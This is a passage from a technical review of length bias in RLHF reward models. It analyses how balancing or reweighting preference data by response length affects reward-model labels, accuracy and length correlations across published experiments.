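In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) used more information to set the weights. They worked with 74,508 pairs from the Skywork preference data and with RM-Bench, a benchmark that pairs correct and incorrect answers in several styles. The correct answer is longer or more heavily formatted in the Easy split, and the incorrect answer is in the Hard split, so a reward model that relies on style does well on Easy and badly on Hard.

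They first trained an ordinary reward model and sampled many slightly altered versions of it. Across these versions, they measured how the loss on each training pair varied with the loss on each split. This estimates how the model's performance on a split would change if the pair were given more weight in training. They then solved for the smallest set of weight changes that should worsen performance on Easy and improve it on Hard, and retrained the model with the new weights.

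Most of the weights were positive, but about 5%, or almost 4,000, were negative. For the pairs with negative weights, Wang and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected answers and used the weight's absolute value. This goes further than any of the other procedures because it reverses the rater's choice. The weights tended to be lower when the chosen answer was longer, but the correlation was only −0.23, so length was evidently not the only factor. That makes sense because the method uses the benchmark to identify correct answers.

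### One bin of 1,000 pairs

The following calculation, with numbers invented for this report, shows how balancing affects the labels in a single bin.

Suppose a bin holds 1,000 pairs with the same length difference, and the longer answer wins 600 of them. Balancing keeps all 400 losses and a random 400 of the 600 wins. Let $p(\Delta q)$ be the original probability that the longer answer wins when it is better than the shorter one by $\Delta q$, which is negative if it is worse. The deletion ignores quality, so it removes one third of the wins at every quality difference and none of the losses. The odds shrink accordingly:

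$$\frac{p_{\text{new}}(\Delta q)}{1-p_{\text{new}}(\Delta q)} = \frac{400}{600}\cdot\frac{p(\Delta q)}{1-p(\Delta q)}$$

Taking logarithms gives

$$\log\frac{p_{\text{new}}(\Delta q)}{1-p_{\text{new}}(\Delta q)} = \log\frac{p(\Delta q)}{1-p(\Delta q)} + \log\tfrac{2}{3}$$

and $\log\tfrac{2}{3}$ is about −0.41. Balancing therefore subtracts 0.41 from the log-odds that the longer answer wins, at any given quality difference. Whether this is a correction or a new bias depends on why the longer answer won 600 times.

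In one version of the bin, the two answers are equally good in all 1,000 pairs, and raters pick the longer one 60% of the time because they like length. In the other version, raters don't favor length. In half of the pairs, the answers are equally good, and raters pick the longer one 50% of the time. In the other half, the longer answer is better, and raters pick it 70% of the time.

| Why the longer answer won | Pairs | Wins and losses before | Wins and losses after | Longer answer's win rate after |
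|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undeserved bonus | Equally good (1,000) | 600 and 400 | 400 and 400 | 50% |
| Better answers | Equally good (500) | 250 and 250 | 167 and 250 | 40% |
| Better answers | Longer one better (500) | 350 and 150 | 233 and 150 | 61% |

If the raters were biased, balancing corrects the labels, and equally good answers win equally often. If the raters were fair, a reward model trained on the balanced labels learns to penalize length. The longer of two equally good answers wins only 40% of the time, and a better answer that is also longer wins 61% of the time instead of 70%. In both cases the longer answer has 400 wins and 400 losses, so a developer who tests the balanced data by always picking the longer answer will find 50% accuracy either way.

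Real datasets probably mix the two. In the earlier model of the labels, a rater's log-odds are $a\,\Delta q + g\,\Delta\ell$, and quality rises with length at the rate $k$. When these effects are small, the log-odds that the longer answer wins in a bin are about $(ak+g)\,\Delta\ell$, and balancing subtracts all of this. The weight on length at a given quality difference then changes from $g$ to $g-(ak+g)=-ak$. This removes the raters' bias but leaves a penalty on length as large as the advantage longer answers had from their quality.

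Balancing cancels less of the length bonus when quality differences are large. Suppose the longer answer is better in half of the pairs and worse in the rest, and raters without a length bias would pick the better answer 73% of the time. The longer answer then needs a bonus of about 0.51 to win 600 of 1,000 pairs, and balancing leaves about 0.11 of it. If unbiased raters would pick the better answer 88% of the time, the longer answer needs a bonus of about 0.91, and more than half of it remains after balancing. So balancing can also correct too little if raters who reliably recognize the better answer also favor length.

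Weights of two thirds shift the labels by 0.41, the same as deletion. The filter that drops pairs with very unequal lengths doesn't shift the labels, because it selects on length regardless of which answer won. The odds at any given length and quality difference stay the same. The filter therefore adds no new penalty for length, but it also doesn't cancel any bonus that raters gave to length in the pairs it keeps.

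Wang and colleagues provide some evidence that overcorrection happens with real data. They trained a reward model with weights based on length alone, at about the same overall strength as their own weights. This model did better on the Hard split than on the Easy one, which means it had come to favor the plainer or shorter style. It also lost much more accuracy on a second benchmark than the model trained with their own weights.

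Even their own weights had this kind of side effect. On safety prompts that should be answered, a full reply is better than a refusal and usually longer. Accuracy on the Easy version of these prompts fell from 96% to 52%. They traced most of the drop to training pairs in which the rejected answer was a short refusal, about 3% of the data. In those pairs, the longer answer was generally better.

### What balancing leaves untouched

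A bin mixes pairs from many prompts. Suppose it holds 100 requests for an explanation, where the longer answer wins 70 times, and 100 narrow factual questions, where it wins 30 times. The longer answer wins half of the 200 pairs, so balancing removes nothing, even though length can predict the label 70% of the time for each type of prompt. The differences that Bu and colleagues found between Reddit forums suggest that such mixtures are common. Balancing each type separately would help, but each bin would hold fewer pairs.

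Hou and colleagues report that their reward model still had biases after they balanced the data. Its scores varied widely between prompts and between tasks such as creative writing and mathematics, partly because of differences in style and length. They dealt with this during optimization by comparing each answer's reward with that of a reference answer to the same prompt.

Length differences also vary inside a bin. A bin for differences of up to 100 tokens might hold 50 pairs in which the preferred answer is about 90 tokens longer and 50 in which it is about 10 tokens shorter. The longer answer wins half the time, but the size of the difference still predicts whether it wins. This is why Hou and colleagues remark that narrower bins reduce length bias more effectively. Bins of 10 tokens make the problem much smaller but don't eliminate it.

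Longer answers also tend to contain more lists, headings and detail, and balancing by length does not control for any of these. If detailed long answers win and padded ones lose, the labels in a balanced bin still favor detail. That is desirable when the detail is useful, but a rater's liking for bullet points also remains in the labels. If two answers are both 200 tokens long, one a list and the other plain prose, balancing does not affect a preference between them because they have no length difference.

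The weights in *Patterning in Practice* suggest that these features are tied to length. Pairs whose chosen answer had more bullet points tended to receive lower weights, with a correlation of −0.073, but the correlation was only 0.005 among pairs whose answers differed in length by fewer than 30 words. Wang and colleagues conclude that their method was not really correcting for formatting separately from length, even though RM-Bench tests for both.

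### The cost in discarded data

If the longer answer wins a share $p$ of the pairs, balancing by deletion can keep at most all the pairs it loses and an equal number that it wins, so at least $2p-1$ of the data must be discarded. For the three datasets that Singhal and colleagues balanced, the accuracies they report for always choosing the longer answer imply the following minimums.

| Dataset | Training pairs | Minimum share discarded | Minimum pairs discarded |
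|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 18,000 | 11.4% | about 2,050 |
| Stack | 100,000 | 19.2% | about 19,200 |
| RLCD | 40,000 | 26.2% | about 10,500 |

The actual losses are probably higher because each bin has to be balanced separately. Suppose two bins hold 100 pairs each, and the longer answer wins 70 in the first and 40 in the second. Balancing them together would remove only 20 pairs, but balancing them separately removes 60, 40 from the first and 20 from the second. Narrower bins can only increase the loss, and a bin in which the longer answer won every pair ends up empty. This is a drawback of the advice to use narrow bins, especially at large length differences, where pairs are scarce.

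The effect of losing pairs is less certain. *LIONs* (2024) compared several ways of filtering preference data for DPO, including by response length, and found that training on ten times as many pairs beat all of them. But when Zhang, Liu and colleagues trained a Llama model on a random 30% of their UltraFeedback pairs, its win rate was 14.7%, compared with 15.2% with all the pairs. If balancing removes a tenth or a quarter of a large dataset, the smaller size alone is therefore unlikely to do much harm.

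Where longer answers usually win, balancing deletes only pairs in which the longer answer won, including pairs in which it was plainly better. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) found that subsets of a single dataset chosen by length led to different training and test results, so which pairs are kept can matter as well as how many.

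Reweighting loses less data than deletion. With weights of two thirds on the 600 wins, the bin of 1,000 pairs is equivalent to about 960 equally weighted pairs by the standard formula for effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, compared with 800 after deletion. Adding pairs instead of removing them also avoids the loss. After *RRM* (2024) added pairs, chosen and rejected answers were more evenly represented in each range of lengths, and the chosen ones were slightly shorter on average.

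## Do reward models trained on balanced data still favor longer answers?

When Singhal and colleagues balanced three preference datasets by length, the reward model's preference for longer answers disappeared on two and hardly changed on the third. For each dataset, they trained one Llama-7B reward model on the original data and another on data balanced in 10-token bins. They then measured the correlation between length and score within sets of eight answers generated for the same prompt.

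| Dataset | What decides the label | Correlation, original data | Correlation, balanced data | Accuracy, original data | Accuracy, balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | A person's judgment | 0.72 | −0.13 | 61.5% | 52.6% |
| Stack | Number of upvotes | 0.55 | −0.09 | 70% | 61.9% |
| RLCD | The prompt behind each answer | 0.67 | 0.62 | 80% | 73.1% |

The squared correlation between length and score is the share of the variation in scores that a linear fit on length explains. This share fell from about 52% to 2% on WebGPT and from 30% to 1% on Stack, but only from 45% to 38% on RLCD.

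The two negative values are small but probably not noise. If length and score were unrelated, their correlation across eight answers would have a standard deviation of about 0.38. Averaged over 500 prompts, the number Singhal and colleagues use for most of their evaluations, the correlation would have a standard deviation of only about 0.02.

Singhal and colleagues go on to ask why length bias emerges "even after balancing", but the table doesn't support so general a claim. The bias persisted on only one of the three datasets, RLCD, which has no human raters. Balancing removed the correlation on the two datasets where people chose between the answers, directly in WebGPT and through upvotes in Stack. RLCD shows that balancing can fail, for reasons the next section discusses, but it is weak evidence about how balancing works with human preferences.

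### How much judgment is left at 52.6%?

A reward model that assigned scores at random would also have no correlation with length, so the drop on WebGPT is an improvement only if the model still scores better answers higher. That is doubtful, because its accuracy is 52.6%, while always choosing the longer answer would have been right 55.7% of the time. With 1,600 test pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the model's accuracy is roughly 50% to 55%. Singhal and colleagues trained each model until its accuracy on the evaluation set stopped rising, and they seem to have reported accuracy on the same pairs, so the 52.6% may be slightly too high.

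The other two models kept more of their accuracy above chance. It fell from 20 points to 11.9 on Stack and from 30 to 23.1 on RLCD, compared with a fall from 11.5 to 2.6 on WebGPT. The Stack result is therefore the best evidence in this experiment that a reward model can learn something other than length from balanced data, and Singhal and colleagues interpret it the same way. On RLCD, balancing lowered accuracy by about seven points and had almost no benefit.

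Part of the lost accuracy comes from the way the models were tested. Singhal and colleagues balanced the training pairs but used the same unbalanced test pairs for every model. Let $s$ be the share of test pairs whose chosen answer is longer, $a$ the accuracy on those pairs, and $b$ the accuracy on the rest. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = s\,a + (1-s)\,b = \frac{a+b}{2} + \Big(s-\tfrac12\Big)(a-b)$$

The last term is a bonus for models that favor longer answers, because longer answers win more often in the test set. On WebGPT, $s$ is about 0.557. If $a$ is 45 points higher than $b$, as in another WebGPT reward model, the bonus is about 2.5 points. A model that stops relying on length loses this bonus even if its judgment is as good as before. But accuracy on WebGPT fell by 8.9 points, so most of the drop must have another cause.

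The smaller amount of training data is unlikely to be a cause of the drop in accuracy. When Singhal and colleagues kept only the half of the WebGPT pairs on which an earlier reward model had low confidence, accuracy was still 58.8%. Balancing probably removed far less than half of the data, yet it lowered accuracy more. This comparison is imperfect because the half was not a random sample, and on Stack the same filter gave an accuracy of 59.5%, which was worse than balancing. The filter also left most of the length preference, with length correlations of 0.67 on WebGPT, 0.31 on Stack and 0.57 on RLCD.

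Another possible explanation is that the training run failed or didn't finish. Singhal and colleagues mention that reward models took longer to converge after some of their changes to the preference data. A repeat of the experiment makes this explanation more plausible.

### A repeat on WebGPT

Bu and colleagues balanced WebGPT with the same 10-token bins, but they built their reward model on Vicuna-7B, a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned on user-shared conversations. Balancing lowered its accuracy from 62.2% to 59.1%, a smaller drop than in the earlier experiment, where accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%. The correlation between length and score fell from 0.51 to −0.11.

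They also report how often each model failed on "length-neutral" pairs, which their appendix defines as pairs whose chosen answer is the shorter one, and on "length-sensitive" pairs, which are all the others. After balancing, the failure rate fell from 0.64 to 0.37 on length-neutral pairs and rose from 0.19 to 0.44 on length-sensitive pairs. The two groups therefore divide the pairs by whether the chosen answer is shorter or longer, and subtracting the failure rates from one gives the accuracies below.

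| Reward model | All pairs | Chosen answer longer | Chosen answer shorter | Mean of the two groups | Correlation with length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62.2% | 80.6% | 35.8% | 58.2% | 0.51 |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | 55.7% | 62.8% | 59.2% | −0.11 |
| ODIN | 57.9% | 54.9% | 61.0% | 57.9% | −0.07 |
| ALBM | 63.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 61.5% | −0.02 |

The methods in the last two rows correct the reward model instead of the data. ODIN learns separate scores for quality and length and discards the length score. Bu and colleagues' method, ALBM, adds some of the length score back, depending on the prompt.

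With both groups weighted equally, balancing raised accuracy from 58.2% to 59.2%. The three points of overall accuracy that the model lost had come from favoring longer answers. Balancing can therefore remove the correlation on WebGPT without destroying the model's ability to judge answers, which suggests that something specific to the earlier training run caused the 52.6%.

The balanced model's remaining ability to identify the chosen answer is modest, however. Judging from the standard model's figures, the chosen answer is longer in about 59% of these test pairs, so always picking the longer answer would score about as well as the balanced model. That rule would get every pair right where the chosen answer is longer and every pair wrong where it is shorter, while the balanced model does somewhat better than chance in both groups.

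Zhao and colleagues found a similar pattern with a correction that does not change the data. They trained a small network to predict the score from length, then trained the reward model to avoid scores that resemble this prediction. For their Qwen model on Anthropic's dialogue data, accuracy on pairs with a longer chosen answer fell from 80.7% to 73.6%, while accuracy on the other pairs rose from 56.9% to 65.7%. Overall accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.8%.

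Bu and colleagues conclude that balancing overcorrects, since failures on pairs with a longer chosen answer more than doubled. Much of that increase would happen in any model that stopped relying on length, because the standard model got many of those pairs right simply by choosing the longer answer. The balanced model is also seven points more accurate when the chosen answer is shorter, even though longer answers win more often in this data, which is better evidence of overcorrection. The overcorrection is small compared with the standard model's gap of 45 points in the other direction.

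### Other base models and other data

Bu and colleagues also balanced the data for two other base models and tested their WebGPT reward models on datasets the models had not been trained on.

| Base model | Test data | Correlation, standard | Correlation, balanced | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | WebGPT | 0.27 | −0.04 | 63.3% | 57.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | WebGPT | 0.44 | 0.12 | 64.5% | 61.0% |
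| Vicuna-7B | Stack | 0.36 | −0.05 | 60.7% | 54.2% |
| Vicuna-7B | Anthropic dialogues | 0.66 | 0.32 | 63.4% | 63.3% |

With Llama-3-8B, the newest of the three base models, a small positive correlation between length and reward remained after balancing. On the Anthropic dialogues, half of the original correlation remained, even though human raters had labeled the balanced training data. So a length preference can persist after balancing on data other than RLCD, though it is weaker there.

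RLCD's prompts also come from Anthropic's dialogue data, so both cases where a substantial correlation remained involve the same kind of conversation. The lack of human raters may therefore not be what makes RLCD unusual. The two cases differ slightly because the RLCD model, unlike the WebGPT model, was trained on such conversations.

The correlations in the two papers also measure different things. Singhal and colleagues compare generated answers to the same prompt, which is the comparison that matters for training a policy. Bu and colleagues use Spearman's correlation, which depends only on the order of the scores and lengths, and they appear to calculate it over all test answers together. A pooled correlation can differ a lot from the correlation within prompts. ALBM's correlation of −0.02 looks the most neutral in their main comparison, but the model is still 16 points more accurate when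 the chosen answer is longer. This accuracy gap is a better guide to the effect of balancing than the pooled correlation, because it comes from comparing answers to the same prompt.

### What a correlation near zero can hide

Even a within-prompt correlation of zero would not show that a reward model is free of length bias. A model that fits balanced labels well should have a correlation close to zero on similar answers whether balancing removed a bias or added a penalty on length, as in the earlier example with fair raters. The values of −0.13, −0.09 and −0.11 could therefore come from an unbiased model or from one that penalizes length. Telling them apart requires a test that varies length while holding quality fixed.

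Bu and colleagues ran a test of this kind on Reddit questions. They lengthened the chosen answer and shortened the rejected one, then did the reverse, and measured the difference in accuracy between the two versions. The standard reward model was the most sensitive to length and ODIN was less sensitive, but Bu and colleagues do not report a result for the model trained on balanced data. Their measure also leaves out the sign of the difference, so it cannot distinguish a model that favors length from one that penalizes it.

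### Several newer reward models penalize verbosity

A more recent paper, *One Bias After Another*, holds correctness fixed and does show the direction of the bias. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct attempted grade-school math problems from GSM8K, a standard collection, 100 times each. The researchers kept one correct solution per problem, averaging 171 words, and one incorrect solution, averaging 184. The same model then rewrote the correct solution to be at least two or three times as long with the same final answer, and these rewrites averaged 477 words.

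An unbiased reward model should prefer the correct solution to the incorrect one equally often in both versions. The researchers tested an older OpenAssistant model based on the small language model DeBERTa, three models from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, and one from the Allen Institute for AI. One of the Skywork models led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time. The last two columns come from a separate measurement, in which each reward model scored 64 ordinary answers to every prompt.

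| Reward model | Concise correct answer wins | Verbose correct answer wins | Difference in points | Within-prompt correlation, AlpacaEval | Within-prompt correlation, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 | 0.09 | −0.02 |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 | 0.07 | −0.01 |
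| Allen Institute Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 | −0.06 | 0.03 |

The DeBERTa model could not distinguish correct from incorrect solutions of similar length. When the correct solution was much longer, the model scored it higher 84% of the time, which seems to reflect little besides a preference for length. The four newer models identified correct solutions far better, but all did worse when the solution was verbose. In that case, the Allen Institute model did only slightly better than chance.

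Some penalty for these verbose solutions is reasonable. Few people need 477 words on a grade-school problem, and the Prolific raters in the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues also tended to prefer unpadded answers to padded ones. The rewrites also came from an 8B model, which may have introduced mistakes or clumsy repetition. The bias is harder to defend when a reward model scores a wrong solution above a correct one because the correct one is long, which is the standard *One Bias After Another* sets.

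The penalty does not seem to be general. A model can evidently penalize a very long math solution and still favor a somewhat longer chat answer. All three Skywork models still slightly favored longer responses among ordinary answers to AlpacaEval's instructions, and on GSM8K the newer models' correlations were close to zero. *PIKA* found a similarly slight tilt among much longer candidate answers, with the responses chosen by reward score averaging 5,343 characters and the rejected ones 4,969. The reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested also tended to favor padded chat answers.

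These correlations are lower than the 0.55 to 0.72 that Singhal and colleagues found in 2023, but the difference is not good evidence that reward models have largely overcome their length bias. The DeBERTa model strongly preferred verbose solutions, yet its correlations here were only 0.17 and 0.30. The measurement used other prompts and a different model to write the answers, which explains at least some of the apparent decline without any improvement in reward models. Comparisons within the table are safer, and by those the newer models depend much less on length than the old one.

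### Did balancing produce the newer models?

*One Bias After Another* attributes the reversal to training data that developers curated to remove the preference for verbose answers. The published account of the Skywork models' data only partly supports this. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe collecting 40 million preference pairs from public sources and training on a curated 26 million with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss.

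Their curation has two stages. In the first, people check the labels against a guideline written for each pair. They must use a search engine to check factual claims and run code to see if it works. Language models then label more pairs, guided by similar examples that people have checked. The second stage extends the process to tens of millions of pairs without further human work, using reward models from the first stage to decide which labels to trust.

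The selection rules in this description are based on agreement with human labels and the reward model's confidence, and none of them makes longer and shorter answers win equally often. Some guidelines may have asked for concise answers, and careful checking could also reduce length bias if it stops labelers from mistaking length for quality. In either case, the reduction would come from better labels rather than from balancing.

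One step could work a little like balancing. After each round, Liu and colleagues test the current reward model on human-checked pairs and look for new pairs that resemble its mistakes. If $p$ is the probability the model gives to the correct label, they retrieve up to

$$k = \begin{cases} 8 & \text{if } p \le 0.5 \\ \lceil 8\,(1-p) \rceil & \text{if } p > 0.5 \end{cases}$$

similar pairs. A pair that the model gets wrong leads to eight new ones, while a pair it gets right with 90% confidence leads to one. A reward model that favors length will mostly be wrong where the shorter answer should win, so this rule would collect more pairs resembling those. But "similar" refers to the prompt and the qualities a good answer should have, and the shorter answer need not win in the new pairs. The second stage may pull the other way. It keeps pairs without relabeling them when the best reward model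 is already confident in their labels, and that could preserve whatever length preference the model has.

The original data may matter more than either rule. Liu and colleagues started with an earlier Skywork collection of about 80,000 pairs, and Bharadwaj and colleagues found no clear preference for longer answers in a sample of Skywork data. If the original labels did not favor longer answers, there was less length bias to correct than in WebGPT or Stack.

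Recent experiments that adjust the data for length rarely isolate the effect of balancing on the reward model. Zhang, Liu and colleagues balance their data only partially and add a length penalty to the loss, so their results reflect both changes. The closest recent equivalent to balancing alone is the overcorrected reward model that Wang, Donoway and Murfet trained on Skywork pairs reweighted only by length. They did not set the weights to make the longer answer win exactly half the time, so their correction may be harsher than balancing. Still, the error is in the same direction as the one Bu and colleagues found on WebGPT, a much older dataset.

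## Why would a reward model learn length when the data is balanced?

Balancing left the RLCD reward model with a correlation of 0.62 between length and score. That is puzzling, because a model gains nothing on balanced data by scoring answers on length alone. Suppose a reward model could see only the length of an answer and gave it $w$ points per token. Its loss would be

$$L(w)=\mathbb{E}\big[\log(1+e^{-w\,\Delta\ell})\big]$$

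where $\Delta\ell$ is the length of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one. In balanced data, a difference of +20 tokens is as common as one of −20. If $w$ is 0.05, the model is right by one point on the first kind of pair and wrong by one point on the second, for an average loss of 0.81. Ignoring length gives 0.69. Every other value of $w$ above or below zero also does worse than zero. So either something besides the token count supported the preference on RLCD, or training never removed a preference that was there from the start.

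### Confident predictions follow length

Singhal and colleagues looked for the cause in individual training pairs. They trained reward models for five epochs, or passes through the data. As in their filter, they measured the model's confidence on each pair by the chosen answer's average lead over the rejected one, leaving out the first epoch because it was too noisy. A large positive value means the pair was easy for the model, and a large negative value means the model scored the rejected answer well above the chosen one.

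The models' confidence stayed near zero for most pairs, so they hardly learned to tell those answers apart. Singhal and colleagues then sorted the pairs by confidence and checked how often the chosen answer was the longer one at each level. That share rose steadily with the models' confidence in the chosen answer. The chosen answer was usually longer in pairs the models confidently got right, while the rejected answer was usually longer in pairs they confidently got wrong.

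They suggest that length bias arises when a model can't find clear features in most of its training data and relies on a few easy pairs instead. Two further runs on RLCD fit this idea. When they removed the pairs with middling confidence, the distribution of confidence kept its shape, which they take to mean that a few pairs are enough for a model to learn length. When they removed the easiest pairs, confidence on the rest clustered around zero, as it had on WebGPT, where the link between confidence and length was strongest.

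The analysis shows that the models' largest leads are associated with length, but it doesn't show why. Any reward model that strongly favors length would produce much the same plot, whatever the source of the bias, because its large leads would usually occur between answers that differ greatly in length. The analysis also doesn't establish that models learn length early. It leaves out the first epoch, and the reward models in the rest of the paper usually trained for only one or two epochs.

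A bigger gap is that Singhal and colleagues do not say that these runs used balanced data, even though they use the analysis to explain why length bias survives balancing. In the original data, the longer answer wins 56% to 63% of pairs, so it would be unsurprising for a model trained on those labels to learn length.

### Easy features and a model built to absorb them

Neural networks often learn strong, simple signals before subtle ones, and a small calculation shows how this can happen. Let the score be a weighted sum of features, $r=\sum_j w_j\phi_j$, with all weights starting at zero. After one training step of size $\eta$, the weight on feature $j$ is

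$$w_j=\tfrac{\eta}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[\Delta\phi_j]$$

where $\Delta\phi_j$ is the chosen answer's value minus the rejected answer's. Suppose two features each favor the chosen answer in 60% of pairs. The first differs by 1 between the two answers, and the second by only 0.1, because the network represents it faintly. The first then gets ten times the weight, and since its differences are also ten times as large, it moves the scores a hundred times as much.

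Length is plausibly a strong signal of this kind. A reward model usually computes its score from the last token, and a trace of that token's position is enough to reveal the answer's length. In the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) offer a related hypothesis, that training compresses many aspects of quality into one number and the model keeps length because it is easier to represent than conciseness. They add no experiment of their own to test this.

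But ease of learning alone does not explain RLCD. If balancing makes the average length difference zero, the formula gives length a weight of zero no matter how strongly the network represents it. Ease of learning can exaggerate a weak pattern in the labels, but the labels must still contain some pattern that correlates with length.

In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues try to make use of how easily reward models learn length. They train two reward models together and multiply their outputs. The main expert has seven billion parameters, while the "bias-only" expert has 560 million and a higher learning rate. They add random noise to the small expert's input, which blurs the meaning of the words but leaves their number unchanged. After training, they discard the small expert and score answers with the main one.

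The method relies on the Bradley-Terry loss making smaller corrections as the chosen answer's lead grows. The gradient on the scores is proportional to $\sigma(-d)$, where $d$ is the chosen answer's lead in the experts' combined score. This factor is 0.5 when the lead is zero but only 0.12 when it is two points. If the small expert already predicts a pair correctly from length, the main expert gets little training signal from that pair.

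On Anthropic's dialogue data, this reduced the Pearson correlation between length and score from 0.39 to 0.30 for a BLOOMZ model and from 0.28 to 0.22 for a Llama model, so most of the correlation remained. The small expert also seems to learn more than length. In tests with BLOOMZ, it matched the human choice in about 67% of pairs, less than a point behind the main expert. Always picking the longer answer matches the human choice in about 58% of the pairs that Zhao and colleagues took from the same data. Shen and colleagues cite earlier work for the claim that small models with high learning rates learn simpler patterns, but their own results don't isolate length as the pattern learned.

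Such an expert, a small model with noisy input, would be a more precise test on balanced data. If it still predicted the balanced RLCD labels, those labels would have to correlate with some shallow feature other than length.

### Bins too wide for short answers

At least four hypotheses could explain the RLCD result, but Singhal and colleagues do not report an experiment that tests them against each other.

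RLCD answers average 45 tokens, so a 10-token bin spans 22% of a typical answer, compared with 6% on WebGPT and 4% on Stack. If, in the bins closest to zero, the longer answer is on average 7 tokens longer when it is preferred and 3 tokens longer when it is rejected, a model that gives a little credit for length gains more on the first group of pairs than it loses on the second.

A difference of a few tokens may also matter more in short answers. Most RLCD answers would fall on the steep part of the curve that Zhao and colleagues fitted, below about 100 tokens. Their method, FiMi-RM, lets the curve take any shape, but the steep part came out almost straight. The method encodes length as 32 numbers, much as language models encode a word's position, and trains a small network to make its predictions correlate as closely as possible with the actual scores.

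The curve comes from Anthropic's dialogues, as do RLCD's prompts, but it shows a reward model trained on unbalanced data. The curve also combines answers to different prompts, so it may partly reflect which prompts get short answers.

*Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports that, on a dataset about utilitarian ethics, every reward model it analyzed tended to prefer the longer candidate. Each additional token raised the odds that a model would prefer a candidate by 7% to 15%, so ten extra tokens would multiply those odds by about two to four. Some of this effect may not be bias, because the longer candidates might have been better on average. The models' accuracy at equal length stayed within three points of their raw accuracy.

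Wide bins probably explain only part of the result. Balancing lowered the RLCD correlation by just 0.05, so for bins to be the full explanation, differences of a few tokens within them would have to produce almost the same correlation as a dataset in which the longer answer won 63% of pairs. That is possible, because a correlation does not measure how many points each token adds, but it seems unlikely. Balancing RLCD again with one-token bins, or training only on pairs of equal length, would test this. If the correlation then fell to about zero, the wide bins were the cause. Singhal and colleagues report results only for bins of ten.

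### Detail that comes with length

The balanced RLCD model was right on 73.1% of test pairs, ten points more than it would have scored by always choosing the longer answer, so it had learned something besides length. It could have learned to look for concrete suggestions or a willingness to engage with the request, because a rejected answer often comes from a model asked to be unhelpful.

Rewarding a feature such as concrete suggestions can produce a correlation between score and length that the training pairs did not contain. Suppose the reward model adds a point for every concrete suggestion. In the balanced pairs, unhelpful answers are sometimes long and rambling, and length does not predict which answer has more suggestions. But Singhal and colleagues measured the correlation on newly generated answers, where each additional suggestion may add 15 tokens. Scores would then rise with length,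 even though the reward model never learned to reward length itself.

This explanation also fits the other two datasets. The balanced WebGPT model did little better than chance, so it had learned few features that could indirectly raise the scores of longer answers. The Stack model learned more, but perhaps upvotes depend on whether a technical answer works, which may have little to do with its length.

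If detail causes the remaining correlation, some of it may reflect a reasonable preference for fuller answers. *One Bias After Another* likewise accepts Hu and colleagues' account of length bias, which relies on the amount of information in an answer.

Testing this explanation requires pairs in which content and length vary separately. *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* trains reward models on such pairs, some with similar content but different lengths and others with different content but similar lengths. Scoring pairs like these with the balanced RLCD model would show whether it responds to content or to length. Of the four explanations, this one seems to me the most likely to account for most of the correlation.

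### Prompts that pull in opposite directions

Length can still predict the labels in balanced data if longer answers win on some prompts and lose on others, but the RLCD figure is hard to explain this way. It is an average of correlations within prompts, so positive and negative ones would cancel. Even if every correlation were 1 or −1, an average of 0.62 would require positive values on 81% of prompts. If the longer answer won 58% of the pairs on those prompts, the shorter one would have to win about 84% on the rest to keep the data balanced. The test prompts could also differ from the training prompts, but both sets come from the same source.

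This would be easy to check. Singhal and colleagues report only the average correlation, but the correlations for individual prompts would show whether they split into two groups. A second run could also balance length separately within each type of prompt.

### A preference left over from pretraining

A reward model starts as a pretrained language model, so it may inherit a length preference. But developers usually add a new final layer with random weights to produce the score, as Bu and colleagues do. Before preference training, the scores might therefore rise with length in one run and fall in another. A consistent preference for longer answers would need another cause.

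Research on other biases shows that the base model can affect what a reward model prefers. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that reward models built on Llama leaned towards words about agency, while those built on Gemma leaned towards words about communion (connection with others). More preference data reduced the gap, but in one family of reward models it was still striking after more than 630,000 preferences. That family keeps the base model's original output layer, which may help preserve the bias. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models slightly favor text written by their own base model, even after accounting for the training data.

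The evidence is mixed. *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) trained seven base models on the same legal-advice data and tested how phrases placed before the text changed their preferences. All seven were susceptible, so the paper suggests that the bias might come from the dataset. None of these three studies tested length.

Pretraining also does not easily explain why RLCD differs from the other datasets. Singhal and colleagues used Llama-7B throughout, and the correlation disappeared on WebGPT, where balancing left at most about 16,000 pairs. RLCD may have kept up to 29,500, so it probably did not lack the data to overwrite a preference left over from pretraining, although that preference might be stronger on short dialogue answers.

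Researchers could test this explanation by measuring the correlation between reward and length before preference training, using several random final layers, and then tracking it as each model trains on balanced data. If the final correlations depended on the initial ones, the preference for length would not have come from the labels.

### Training on random labels

A more drastic test is to remove all information from the labels. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) trained reward models on Anthropic's dialogue data after randomly swapping the chosen and rejected answers in up to half of the pairs. At 50%, the labels are random, so apart from chance differences, they are balanced for length, detail and every other feature on every type of prompt.

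The scores still correlated with length, at 0.16 with the original labels and 0.39 with random ones. This is the most direct evidence here that a reward model can favor longer answers even when the labels don't, and it rules out wide bins, detail and differences between prompts as causes in that experiment. The remaining possible causes are the pretrained network, the random final layer and the training process.

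The increase from 0.16 to 0.39 is less certain than the 0.39 itself. The paper gives the first figure as $r$ and the second as $\rho$, which usually stand for different correlation coefficients. A correlation also ignores the size of the scores. The best a model can do with random labels is to score both answers equally, so length may only be correlated with small score differences that training failed to remove. On RLCD, by contrast, the scores also had to separate good answers from bad ones well enough to reach 73.1%.

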